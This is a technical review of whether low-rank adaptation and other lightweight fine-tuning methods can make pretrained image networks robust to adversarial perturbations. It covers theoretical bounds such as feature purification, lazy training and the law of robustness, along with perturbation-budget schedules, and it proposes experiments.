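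As further evidence, Yuan and colleagues measured the distance between each adapted network's weights and those of the fully fine-tuned network, and found that FullLoRA was closer than LoRA. To compute this distance, they merged the new scales and shifts into the frozen network's normalisation layers. But the new normalisation acts only on the low-rank path and, as they note, prevents merging the update into W, so the merged network is a different function from the one they trained. Distance between weights is also a loose measure of similarity, because networks with different weights can make the same predictions.

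### Do adversarial updates need more rank than clean ones?

To test whether robustness needs a higher rank, one could fully fine-tune one backbone twice, once on clean images and once on attacked images, then subtract the pretrained weights from each result and compare the singular values of the two differences. If the adversarial difference spread over many more directions, robustness would be harder to achieve with low-rank methods than clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues measured the size of the weight differences but not their rank.

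Very low ranks can be enough on clean tasks. Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at ranks from 1 to 64. Accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. The updates learned at ranks 8 and 64 also shared their strongest directions, which suggests that the extra rank held mostly noise.

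FullLoRA gained 2.0 points of robust accuracy between ranks 8 and 64, so rank seems to matter more for it than for the GPT-3 language tasks, but its clean accuracy also rose by 2.3 points. Adversarial training of an image model may need a higher rank for both kinds of accuracy, or the language tasks may be closer to what GPT-3 had already learned. Hu and colleagues expect a small rank to fail in some cases, such as a task in a different language from the pretraining data, where they think retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

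*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* also found that clean adaptation leaves the strongest directions of the frozen matrix alone. In one layer of GPT-3, the rank-4 update had a Frobenius norm of 6.91, while the frozen matrix had a norm of only 0.32 in the update's directions and 21.67 in its own four strongest directions. So the update amplified directions that pretraining had learned but barely used. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a low-rank update that lowers a layer's Lipschitz constant as much as possible has to cancel the strongest directions instead. The same measurement on a trained FullLoRA model would show whether adversarial LoRA updates are closer to amplifying weak directions or cancelling strong ones.

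### The case that a small correction is enough

Hu and colleagues also write that a theoretical result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, a co-author of the LoRA paper, and Yuanzhi Li suggests that low-rank adaptation can be useful for adversarial training. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), the work they cite, analyses a two-layer network trained first on clean data and then on attacked data. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training mostly keeps the features that clean training found and cleans up a small part of each.

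Their data follow the kind of sparse-coding model that Xing and colleagues also used. Each input is

x = Mz + ξ

where the columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, z lists how strongly each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d patterns are present in any one input. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w* of roughly equal size. A photograph made of a few strokes and textures out of a large stock is a rough analogy.

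After clean training, a typical hidden unit that has specialised in pattern j has weights of the form

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · (sum of w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′ over all other patterns j′)

up to constant factors. The first term is a clean pattern detector. The second is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, a faint trace of every other pattern. Gradient descent adds the mixture because its direction correlates slightly with the label at every step, and clean training has no reason to remove it.

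A numerical example shows why the mixture is harmless on clean data but dangerous under attack. With d = 10,000 patterns, k = 25 and the hidden constants set to 1, the mixture has weight 0.0025 on each pattern and a total length of 0.25. A clean input of length 1 contains 25 patterns with strength about 0.2 and random signs, so the mixture adds about 0.0025 to the unit's signal, while the unit's own pattern adds 0.2. An attacker can spread a perturbation of length 0.1 over all 10,000 patterns, which no clean input does, and shift the signal by 0.025, ten times the mixture's effect on a clean input. The mixture points in almost the same direction in every unit, so one perturbation pushes them all the same way.

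Allen-Zhu and Li prove that in this setting clean training gives near-perfect clean accuracy but near-zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training of the resulting network then reaches near-perfect robust accuracy. As d grows, the total squared change in the hidden weights during adversarial training shrinks toward zero relative to their total squared size.

This does not yet establish that a low-rank update would be enough. The theorem limits the size of the change but not its rank, and a small change can have full rank. For example, adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry of a 768×768 identity matrix makes a change whose squared Frobenius norm is 1% of the original matrix's, but the best rank-32 approximation of that change captures only 4.2% of its squared norm.

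The simplified formula for the hidden weights gives better support. If every unit contains the same mixture, up to scale, a rank-1 update can remove it by subtracting a multiple of one vector from each row of the weight matrix. This also removes part of each unit's own pattern, but too little to matter. The remark by Hu and colleagues is therefore reasonable for this model. However, the theorem only bounds the mixture's coefficients, so they could differ between units, and removing a varied mixture would take a higher rank.

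For deep networks, Allen-Zhu and Li offer experiments rather than proofs. They adversarially trained a ResNet-34 that started with over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, reaching over 42% robust accuracy while keeping clean accuracy above 65%. Most units' weights before and after this training were strongly correlated, with 0.8 suggested as a typical threshold for "strongly". But a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the new weights' squared length outside the old direction, which is hardly a small part. With many units changing in different directions, the overall change need not be low-rank.

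The theory also does not cover methods that leave the fragile layer unchanged. In the two-layer network, only the hidden weights are trained, so the correction happens there. A LoRA update to those weights could make this correction, but a new output layer could not.

### Many parameters can still fail

A result in the same work counts against lightweight methods. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that several simpler models, including linear classifiers, fixed-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel of their network, cannot be robust on a version of the sparse-coding data, whatever algorithm trains them. The neural tangent kernel is the model one gets by using the random starting weights to fix which ReLU units are on for each input, and training only the values the active units pass on.

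The robust error of these models is at least about one half, no better than guessing between two classes, even when the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1/k¹⁰⁰. The adversarially trained network withstands much larger changes, of about 1/k^1.76 per coordinate. The clean classes in this version are linearly separable, so the failure is not due to hard data.

Intuitively, robustness here depends on thresholds. A linear classifier adds up the attacker's tiny changes to all d patterns, so in the example above a Euclidean perturbation of about 1/√d = 0.01 can flip its prediction. A unit with a suitable threshold does not respond to patterns whose strength is close to zero, so the attacker gains only by changing the 25 patterns that are present and needs a perturbation of about 1/√k = 0.2. Random weights put the thresholds in the wrong places, and a neural tangent kernel cannot move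 them.

This result is the most instructive one on how many parameters robustness needs. The kernel model can have as many units as any fixed power of d, each with d trainable parameters, and for each such power there is a version of the data on which it fails. It can therefore fail with far more trainable parameters than the two-layer network that succeeds. The successful network can change which inputs activate its units, an ability that a parameter count does not measure.

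A linear probe on frozen features, like the kernel, reweights fixed signals. But the lower bound is for signals from random weights, so it does not carry over to probes on a pretrained backbone, whose features are learned. LoRA is even further from the kernel model, since an update inside the network can switch units on and off.

### Staying close to the starting weights

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove a related limit concerning how far the weights move. In lazy training, a regime often studied in theory, a very wide network fits its data while each unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. They define "close" as within C₀/√m, where m is the number of hidden units and C₀ is a constant.

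Their argument for a two-layer network with inputs of length 1 has three steps:

- The output is of moderate size, roughly a constant that doesn't grow with the input dimension d.
- The gradient of the output with respect to the input has length at least √d/4, because the random weights are large compared with the permitted movement.
- The gradient barely changes within a distance of about 1/√d, so a single step along it keeps its full effect.

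A step of length proportional to 1/√d is then enough to flip the prediction. For d = 784, the gradient length is at least 7, so a step of about 0.14 would flip an output of 1. The result covers every network in the lazy regime, so adversarial training within that regime cannot avoid it. On any data distribution over inputs of length 1, the robust error is at least 90%.

The theorem applies only to inputs of very high dimension d. It requires a network width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant were 1, both conditions could hold only when d exceeds about 3 million, whereas a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. For networks of ordinary size, the experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

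Wang and colleagues adversarially trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and after each step they pulled every unit's weights back to within a fixed distance of their starting values. With 784 pixels and a perturbation of length 0.2, robust accuracy under PGD was zero when the permitted distance was small. Once it slightly exceeded 25/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, the networks became completely robust to the attack.

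They read this as evidence that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. Even so, moving each unit by less than 3% of its length was enough. With 1,000 hidden units, 25/√m is 0.79, while a random unit with 784 weights has a length of about 28. The task was easy, though, and robustness was tested only against PGD.

That fits with feature purification, where a small change to the weights can also make a large difference. But Wang and colleagues measure distance from random weights, while Allen-Zhu and Li measure it from features that clean training has already learned, which is closer to fine-tuning. LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not how far it can change, so a rank-1 update can take the weights well outside any lazy region.

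### The law of robustness

The best-known argument for needing many parameters concerns the whole network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training inputs of dimension d with noisy labels, and a family of functions described by p parameters. They prove that, with high probability, every function in the family that fits the training labels better than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least

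(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and ε is how far the training error falls below it. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd.

The proof is a counting argument. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For any of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

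At first sight, this is bad news for LoRA. Rank-32 LoRA on a ViT-B trains 4.72 million numbers, and full fine-tuning trains 85.15 million. If p counts trainable parameters, the smallest Lipschitz constant that the law permits is larger for LoRA by a factor of

√(85.15 / 4.72) ≈ 4.25

Whether p should count only trainable parameters depends on where the frozen ones came from. Bubeck and Sellke define p as the number of parameters that vary within the family. Frozen weights chosen before the training data are drawn add no new functions to the family, so p excludes them, as with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. If the pretraining data include the fine-tuning data, the frozen weights may already have fitted some of the label noise, so p must include them too. The ratio then falls to about 1. This is the case in the ImageNet experiments by Yuan and colleagues, where LoRA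 trailed full fine-tuning by 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 on CIFAR-10. The law does not explain the larger gap.

Letting a method choose which weights to train adds freedom, but only by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke show that if only s of a model family's p parameters are nonzero, s times a logarithm of p replaces p in their bound. Applying this result to the difference from the frozen weights covers sparse fine-tuning, where the method may train any 5% of the weights.

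The factor of 4.25 is a ratio between two lower bounds, and several conditions separate it from a prediction about robust accuracy.

**The bounds may be too low to matter.** CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. Ignoring constants, √(nd/p) is 5.7 for LoRA and 1.3 for full fine-tuning. If 2% of the labels were wrong in a two-class version of the task, with labels of +1 and −1, σ would be 0.28. Since ε/σ cannot exceed σ, the bounds would be at most about 1.6 and 0.4, even for a perfect fit. Any function that gives +1 and −1 to two inputs of length 1 needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the inputs are at most 2 apart. In this example, the law adds nothing for full fine-tuning and very little for LoRA, and logarithmic factors lower both bounds further.

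**The dimension may be much smaller than the pixel count.** Images fill only a small part of pixel space, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension in place of d. By this measure, rank-32 LoRA has enough parameters for CIFAR-10 if the effective dimension is 94 or less. In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. But they assume a much higher figure in their own rough calculation, and conclude that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. With 40 dimensions and their 14 million images, the result would be about 0.6 billion, within the size of the networks that researchers were already training.

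The law applies only when the network fits the noise in its training data, meaning that its training error falls below the noise level. Adversarially trained networks often fit their data less closely than that. Yuan's LoRA model classified 84.11% of clean test images correctly, and if its training accuracy is similar, the law does not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training early as a way around the law.

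**The inputs have to satisfy isoperimetry**, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly on a sphere, but it is hard to check for photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) adds that isoperimetry improves on a general-purpose concentration bound only for functions with a Lipschitz constant below √(d/c), where c measures how well the condition holds. For CIFAR-10 with c = 1, that is about 55. Bubeck and Sellke say that under a weaker condition the bound would become n√d/p. LoRA's bound would then be 0.59, 18 times the 0.03 for full fine-tuning, but both values would be too small to restrict either method. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) looks for versions of the law that don't require isoperimetry.

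**The law assumes bounded weights.** Bubeck and Sellke assume that every weight is bounded by a polynomial in n and d, and prove that the law fails without this assumption for networks of three or more layers. They left the two-layer case open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies it.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust at a given budget, as the worked example showed, so the constant alone does not determine robust accuracy. The law is also stated for Euclidean distance. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law for per-pixel budgets but do not prove it.

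In FullLoRA's rank sweep, going from rank 8 to rank 64 lowers the law's minimum by a factor of about 2.8, and robust accuracy rose by two points. Aurora's minimum is about 31 times that of full fine-tuning, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.87%, over four-fifths of full fine-tuning's score. UniPELT has a lower minimum than LoRA but was less robust. These results are all consistent with a lower bound, but the bound gives little help in choosing a rank.

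## Is the shortfall caused by the frozen weights or by the training?

Training alone can cause the worst failures. On hard tasks, full adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary backbone can end close to random guessing even though every weight is trainable, and gradually raising the perturbation budget prevents this. A near-zero score for LoRA or adapters on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the frozen weights are the cause. The shortfall on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence, because full fine-tuning does well there, while adapters and prompts trained with the same recipe score 17 to 21 points lower.

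### When full fine-tuning fails

Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned six non-robust backbones for 50 epochs with nothing frozen. The backbones were a ViT-B, a Swin-B, a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B (a more recent convolutional network) and two CLIP image networks. The tasks were Caltech256 and four sets of closely related classes (bird species, dog breeds, car models and aircraft variants). On ViT-B and Swin-B, a constant budget of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and some runs ended below 5% clean accuracy.

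The failing networks start learning late. Validation accuracy rises from the first epoch in ordinary fine-tuning, whereas in adversarial fine-tuning it can stay near zero for many epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues define the start of learning as the epoch when validation accuracy passes 5%. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the car models and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some runs never passed 5%. The correlation between the delay and the final loss of accuracy was above 90%.

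That correlation is partly built in, since a run that never passes 5% must also finish below 5%. Still, a late start leaves little time to catch up. A network that starts learning at epoch 37 of 50 has 13 epochs left, and the cosine schedule has by then cut its learning rate to about 16% of the peak, assuming the schedule ends at zero.

During the delay, the network may be giving almost the same answer for every image. For Swin-B on the car models, the clean and adversarial losses were nearly equal for the first 20 epochs, as they would be in that case, because no perturbation can change a constant answer. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse in the same way. Perhaps the attack reverses the pretrained features so thoroughly that ignoring them is the quickest way to lower the loss. Ngnawé and colleagues say only that the attack distorts the features the task needs, and they leave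 open whether the delay is the sole cause of the failures.

### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the training budget ε with the epoch t:

- ε = 0 while t < T₁;
- ε = ε_g · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) while T₁ ≤ t < T₂;
- ε = ε_g from T₂ onwards.

Here ε_g is the target budget, T₁ is 12 and T₂ is 37. With a target of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The budget reaches 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and stays at the full 4/255 for the last 13 epochs. The table compares this schedule with a constant budget of 4/255.

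| Backbone and task | Clean, constant | Clean, schedule | Robust, constant | Robust, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT, cars | 4.90% | 86.70% | 3.00% | 58.60% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, aircraft | 3.10% | 81.70% | 2.50% | 50.70% |
| ViT-B, aircraft | 6.40% | 58.60% | 2.80% | 13.20% |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 79.97% | 85.43% | 57.16% | 56.39% |
| ConvNeXt-B, dogs | 68.90% | 78.39% | 31.61% | 26.31% |

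The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of backbone and task. It lowered robust accuracy in nine of them, all of which had already reached at least 19% robust accuracy with the constant budget. So the schedule prevents collapse, but in runs that already work it can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy.

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate with the constant budget and reused it for the schedule, so better tuning does not explain the schedule's advantage. The search may still have hurt the constant-budget runs. They searched for 30 minutes per configuration, compared runs by clean accuracy, and used a method that stops weak runs early, which is a poor way to tune networks that start learning late.

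Switching to AutoAttack, a stronger attack, barely changed the result. On Swin-B, the scheduled runs kept 42.0% on the cars and 31.4% on the aircraft, compared with 43.2% and 32.0% under the ten-step APGD attack used elsewhere.

Raising the attack budget gradually matters as much as starting with clean images. When Swin-B trained on clean car images for 12 epochs and then jumped straight to 4/255, it finished with 1.4% robust accuracy, compared with 31.9% under a constant budget. Five clean epochs followed by a 20-epoch rise gave 48.6%, which is 5.4 points better than the default schedule. With the same network, data and final budget, robust accuracy can therefore range from about 1% to 49% depending on when the attack strengthens.

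### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a new score, expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

expected robustness = (1/ε_g) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_g

The score is the area under the line through accuracies measured at every 1/255 step in perturbation size. It distinguishes models that have the same clean and robust accuracy but differ at the perturbation sizes in between. The schedule raised the score in all 30 combinations at 4/255.

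Expected robustness also hides losses at the target budget. ConvNeXt-B on the dog breeds gained 2.6 points of expected robustness while its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by 5.3 points. With a budget of 8/255, the scheduled ViT-B on the cars has an expected robustness of 35.18% but a robust accuracy of only 9.00% at the full budget. Expected robustness assumes an attacker who picks a strength at random, but an attacker who wants the model to fail would use the full budget. A claim about a ceiling on robust accuracy therefore has to rest on robust accuracy at the target budget.

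### What full fine-tuning can tell us about lightweight methods

If full fine-tuning can fail this badly, a lightweight method's low score can't show that its frozen weights are the limit unless full fine-tuning does well under the same recipe. Hua and colleagues concluded that lightweight methods fail or do much worse from standard backbones, and they ran full fine-tuning alongside those methods. The table compares their Caltech256 scores at 8/255 with those from the scheduled runs of Ngnawé and colleagues, who used the same data split.

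| Backbone | Best lightweight method, constant budget | Full fine-tuning, constant budget | Full fine-tuning, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 16.07% (bias terms) | 25.91% | 26.89% |
| Swin-B | 18.36% (prompts) | 34.77% | 38.67% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 6.60% (adapters) | 5.29% | 33.70% |

The comparison is approximate because the scheduled runs were attacked with APGD instead of ordinary PGD, and the two groups may have started from different versions of the ViT-B and Swin-B weights.

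The CLIP row provides no evidence about the effect of freezing, because full fine-tuning failed as well. With the schedule, a fully trainable CLIP network then classified about a third of images correctly under attack. LoRA or adapters might have gained just as much from the schedule, or nothing.

These numbers also weaken Hua and colleagues' second conclusion from CLIP, that pretraining on a larger dataset cannot replace robust pretraining. On the cars dataset at 4/255, the non-robust CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.1% robust accuracy with the schedule, while an adversarially pretrained ImageNet ConvNeXt with a constant budget reached 68.4%. But on Caltech256 the adversarially pretrained network was well ahead, at 67.1% to 52.7%.

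The objection is weaker for ViT-B and Swin-B. Full fine-tuning worked tolerably well with a constant budget, and the scheduled runs are only 1 to 4 points higher, while the best lightweight method trails by 10 points or more. This still doesn't prove that the frozen weights impose a ceiling. LoRA's 1% on the same task was a separate training failure, and the delay, which nobody has measured for a lightweight method, could be longer when only a few parameters are trainable.

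On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning did well in both main comparisons, so a collapse can't explain LoRA's deficit of about 3 points. But a budget schedule can change robust accuracy by about that much on an easy task. On Imagenette at 8/255, where a constant budget works well, the schedule raised the robust accuracy of a fully trainable Swin-B from 66.17% to 69.08% and of a ConvNeXt-B from 68.87% to 71.32%. Yuan and colleagues describe no schedule in their training. Adding one might close LoRA's gap, or widen it if full fine-tuning benefits more.

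### The starting point of the output layer

Adversarial fine-tuning usually starts with a random output layer, but Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), the two-stage recipe of Hua and colleagues, first trains that layer adversarially. On an adversarially pretrained Swin-B, this raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning at 8/255 from 59.12% to 60.85% on CIFAR-10, from 49.13% to 55.42% on Caltech256, and from 24.79% to 45.57% on the dog breeds.

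On the dogs, the linear probe alone had 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy, and full fine-tuning from that starting point finished at 91.55% and 45.57%. The two networks also have identical AutoAttack scores at both 4/255 and 8/255. Full fine-tuning after the probe therefore added almost nothing, and the 21-point gain is robustness that full fine-tuning had lost by starting from a random output layer. Full fine-tuning could always have represented the probe's solution, so the shortfall came entirely from training.

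Much of the benefit on Caltech256 came from simply having a working output layer. When Hua and colleagues trained the first-stage layer on clean images instead, full fine-tuning reached 52.85%, a gain of 3.7 points compared with RoLI's 6.3. On CIFAR-10, however, the clean-trained layer gave a gain of only 0.2 points, compared with RoLI's 1.7.

RoLI needs a robust backbone, because a probe on fragile features has almost no robustness to transfer. A non-robust backbone can still supply a classifier that works on clean images. Epsilon-Scheduling trains one in its 12 clean epochs, and the few-shot LoRA runs of Ghiasvand and colleagues used CLIP's text-based classifier. The Swin-B run that jumped straight to 4/255 collapsed, which shows that such a classifier does not prevent collapse by itself.

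### Learning rates

Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. That looks odd, but LoRA needs a larger rate under plain gradient descent. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W and η the learning rate. The first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient at first and only B moves. The adapted matrix changes by

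−ηG·AᵀA

If the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and variance s², then AᵀA averages r·s² times the identity matrix, where r is the rank. At rank 32 with s² = 1/768, LoRA's first step is on average about 4% as large as full fine-tuning's, so LoRA needs 24 times the learning rate to match it. The right factor depends on how A is initialized and on the constant that many LoRA versions use to scale the update.

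Hua and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so this calculation does not apply to their runs. That also explains why the rates in the two studies are so far apart.

A poor learning rate can ruin even a fully trainable network that starts out robust. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2024), in *AutoLoRa*, fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at three learning rates. The standard method scored 24.07% under AutoAttack at a rate of 0.001 and 18.29% at 0.03. TWINS, a method that keeps the normalisation statistics from pretraining alongside new ones, scored 25.45% at 0.01, its best rate, but only 1.00% at 0.03, which is chance level for 100 classes.

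Lightweight methods have had less careful tuning than these differences call for, since neither main comparison lists a separate rate for each backbone.

### Conflict between clean and adversarial gradients

Xu and colleagues blame part of this instability on training with two goals at once. Their standard method adds a clean loss to an adversarial loss that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They computed the gradient of each loss with respect to the backbone's weights, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. On CIFAR-10 and on a set of texture photographs, the cosine stayed negative throughout training, so a small step that lowered one loss tended to raise the other.

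Some of this conflict comes from the choice of loss. The adversarial term penalises differences in output, so a useless classifier that gives every image the same output minimises it, which pulls against the clean term. The LoRA experiments of Hua and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used only the classification loss on attacked images, and the measurement does not show how strong the conflict is there. Ngnawé and colleagues did see a related effect in a non-robust Swin-B on the cars, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss and raised the adversarial one.

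AutoLoRa separates the two goals by training a LoRA branch on clean images and the backbone on attacked ones. The backbone also learns to match the branch's clean predictions. The weight on the adversarial terms grows as clean training accuracy rises, so AutoLoRa, too, emphasizes the task before robustness. Xu and colleagues discard the LoRA branch after training. The name is misleading here because the whole backbone changes and the low-rank branch supplies no robustness directly.

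They report one test that starts from a ResNet-18 without robust pretraining. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Pretraining and fine-tuning method | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, standard method | 13.33% | 7.23% |
| Ordinary pretraining, AutoLoRa | 27.21% | 9.63% |
| Robust pretraining (4/255), standard method | 30.08% | 23.49% |
| Robust pretraining (4/255), AutoLoRa | 32.71% | 27.34% |

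On CIFAR-100, starting from a non-robust network led to a shortfall of 16.8 points with the standard method and 5.5 with AutoLoRa. The standard method may have been at a disadvantage, since its learning rate came from earlier work on robust backbones. On the textures, AutoLoRa hardly helped, and a gap of 17.7 points remained. Frozen weights did not cause that gap, because no weights were frozen. The texture set has only 120 images in each of 47 classes, which may be too few to rebuild a non-robust network.

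### A schedule for LoRA and adapters

No published study seems to have tested a perturbation schedule with LoRA or adapters, and Ngnawé and colleagues name LoRA as future work. The experiment would need little compute by the standards of this field. It would train a standard ViT-B, a standard Swin-B and a CLIP ViT-B with full fine-tuning, LoRA and adapters, running each combination once with a constant perturbation budget and once with a schedule. CIFAR-10 would serve as an easy task, Caltech256 as one of medium difficulty, and the car-model dataset as one where training with a constant budget often collapses.

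Every combination would need its own learning rate, chosen by robust accuracy on validation images after complete runs. T₁ and T₂ should not be reused unchanged, because LoRA may learn the clean task at a different speed. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried an automatic schedule that starts raising the budget once validation accuracy stops improving. On the aircraft at 4/255, it gave Swin-B 29.4% robust accuracy, against 32.0% for the fixed schedule. That loss is small, and the automatic schedule would adapt to each method. The final comparison should use AutoAttack at the full budget.

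If scheduled LoRA came close to scheduled full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and the cars dataset, the training would have caused the earlier failures. A persistent gap would be harder to interpret. Repeating the LoRA runs at rank 768 on the same matrices would help narrow down the cause, because that rank removes the low-rank restriction for a ViT-B. If robust accuracy stayed low, rank would not be the obstacle.

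A second check takes LoRA's starting values from the scheduled, fully fine-tuned network, which already works. It subtracts the pretrained weights from that network's weights and uses the best rank-32 approximation of each difference to initialize B and A. The remaining weights go back to their pretrained values, and adversarial training continues from there. If this run ends up more robust than LoRA started in the usual way, then ordinary LoRA training missed a better solution that was possible with the same frozen weights and rank.
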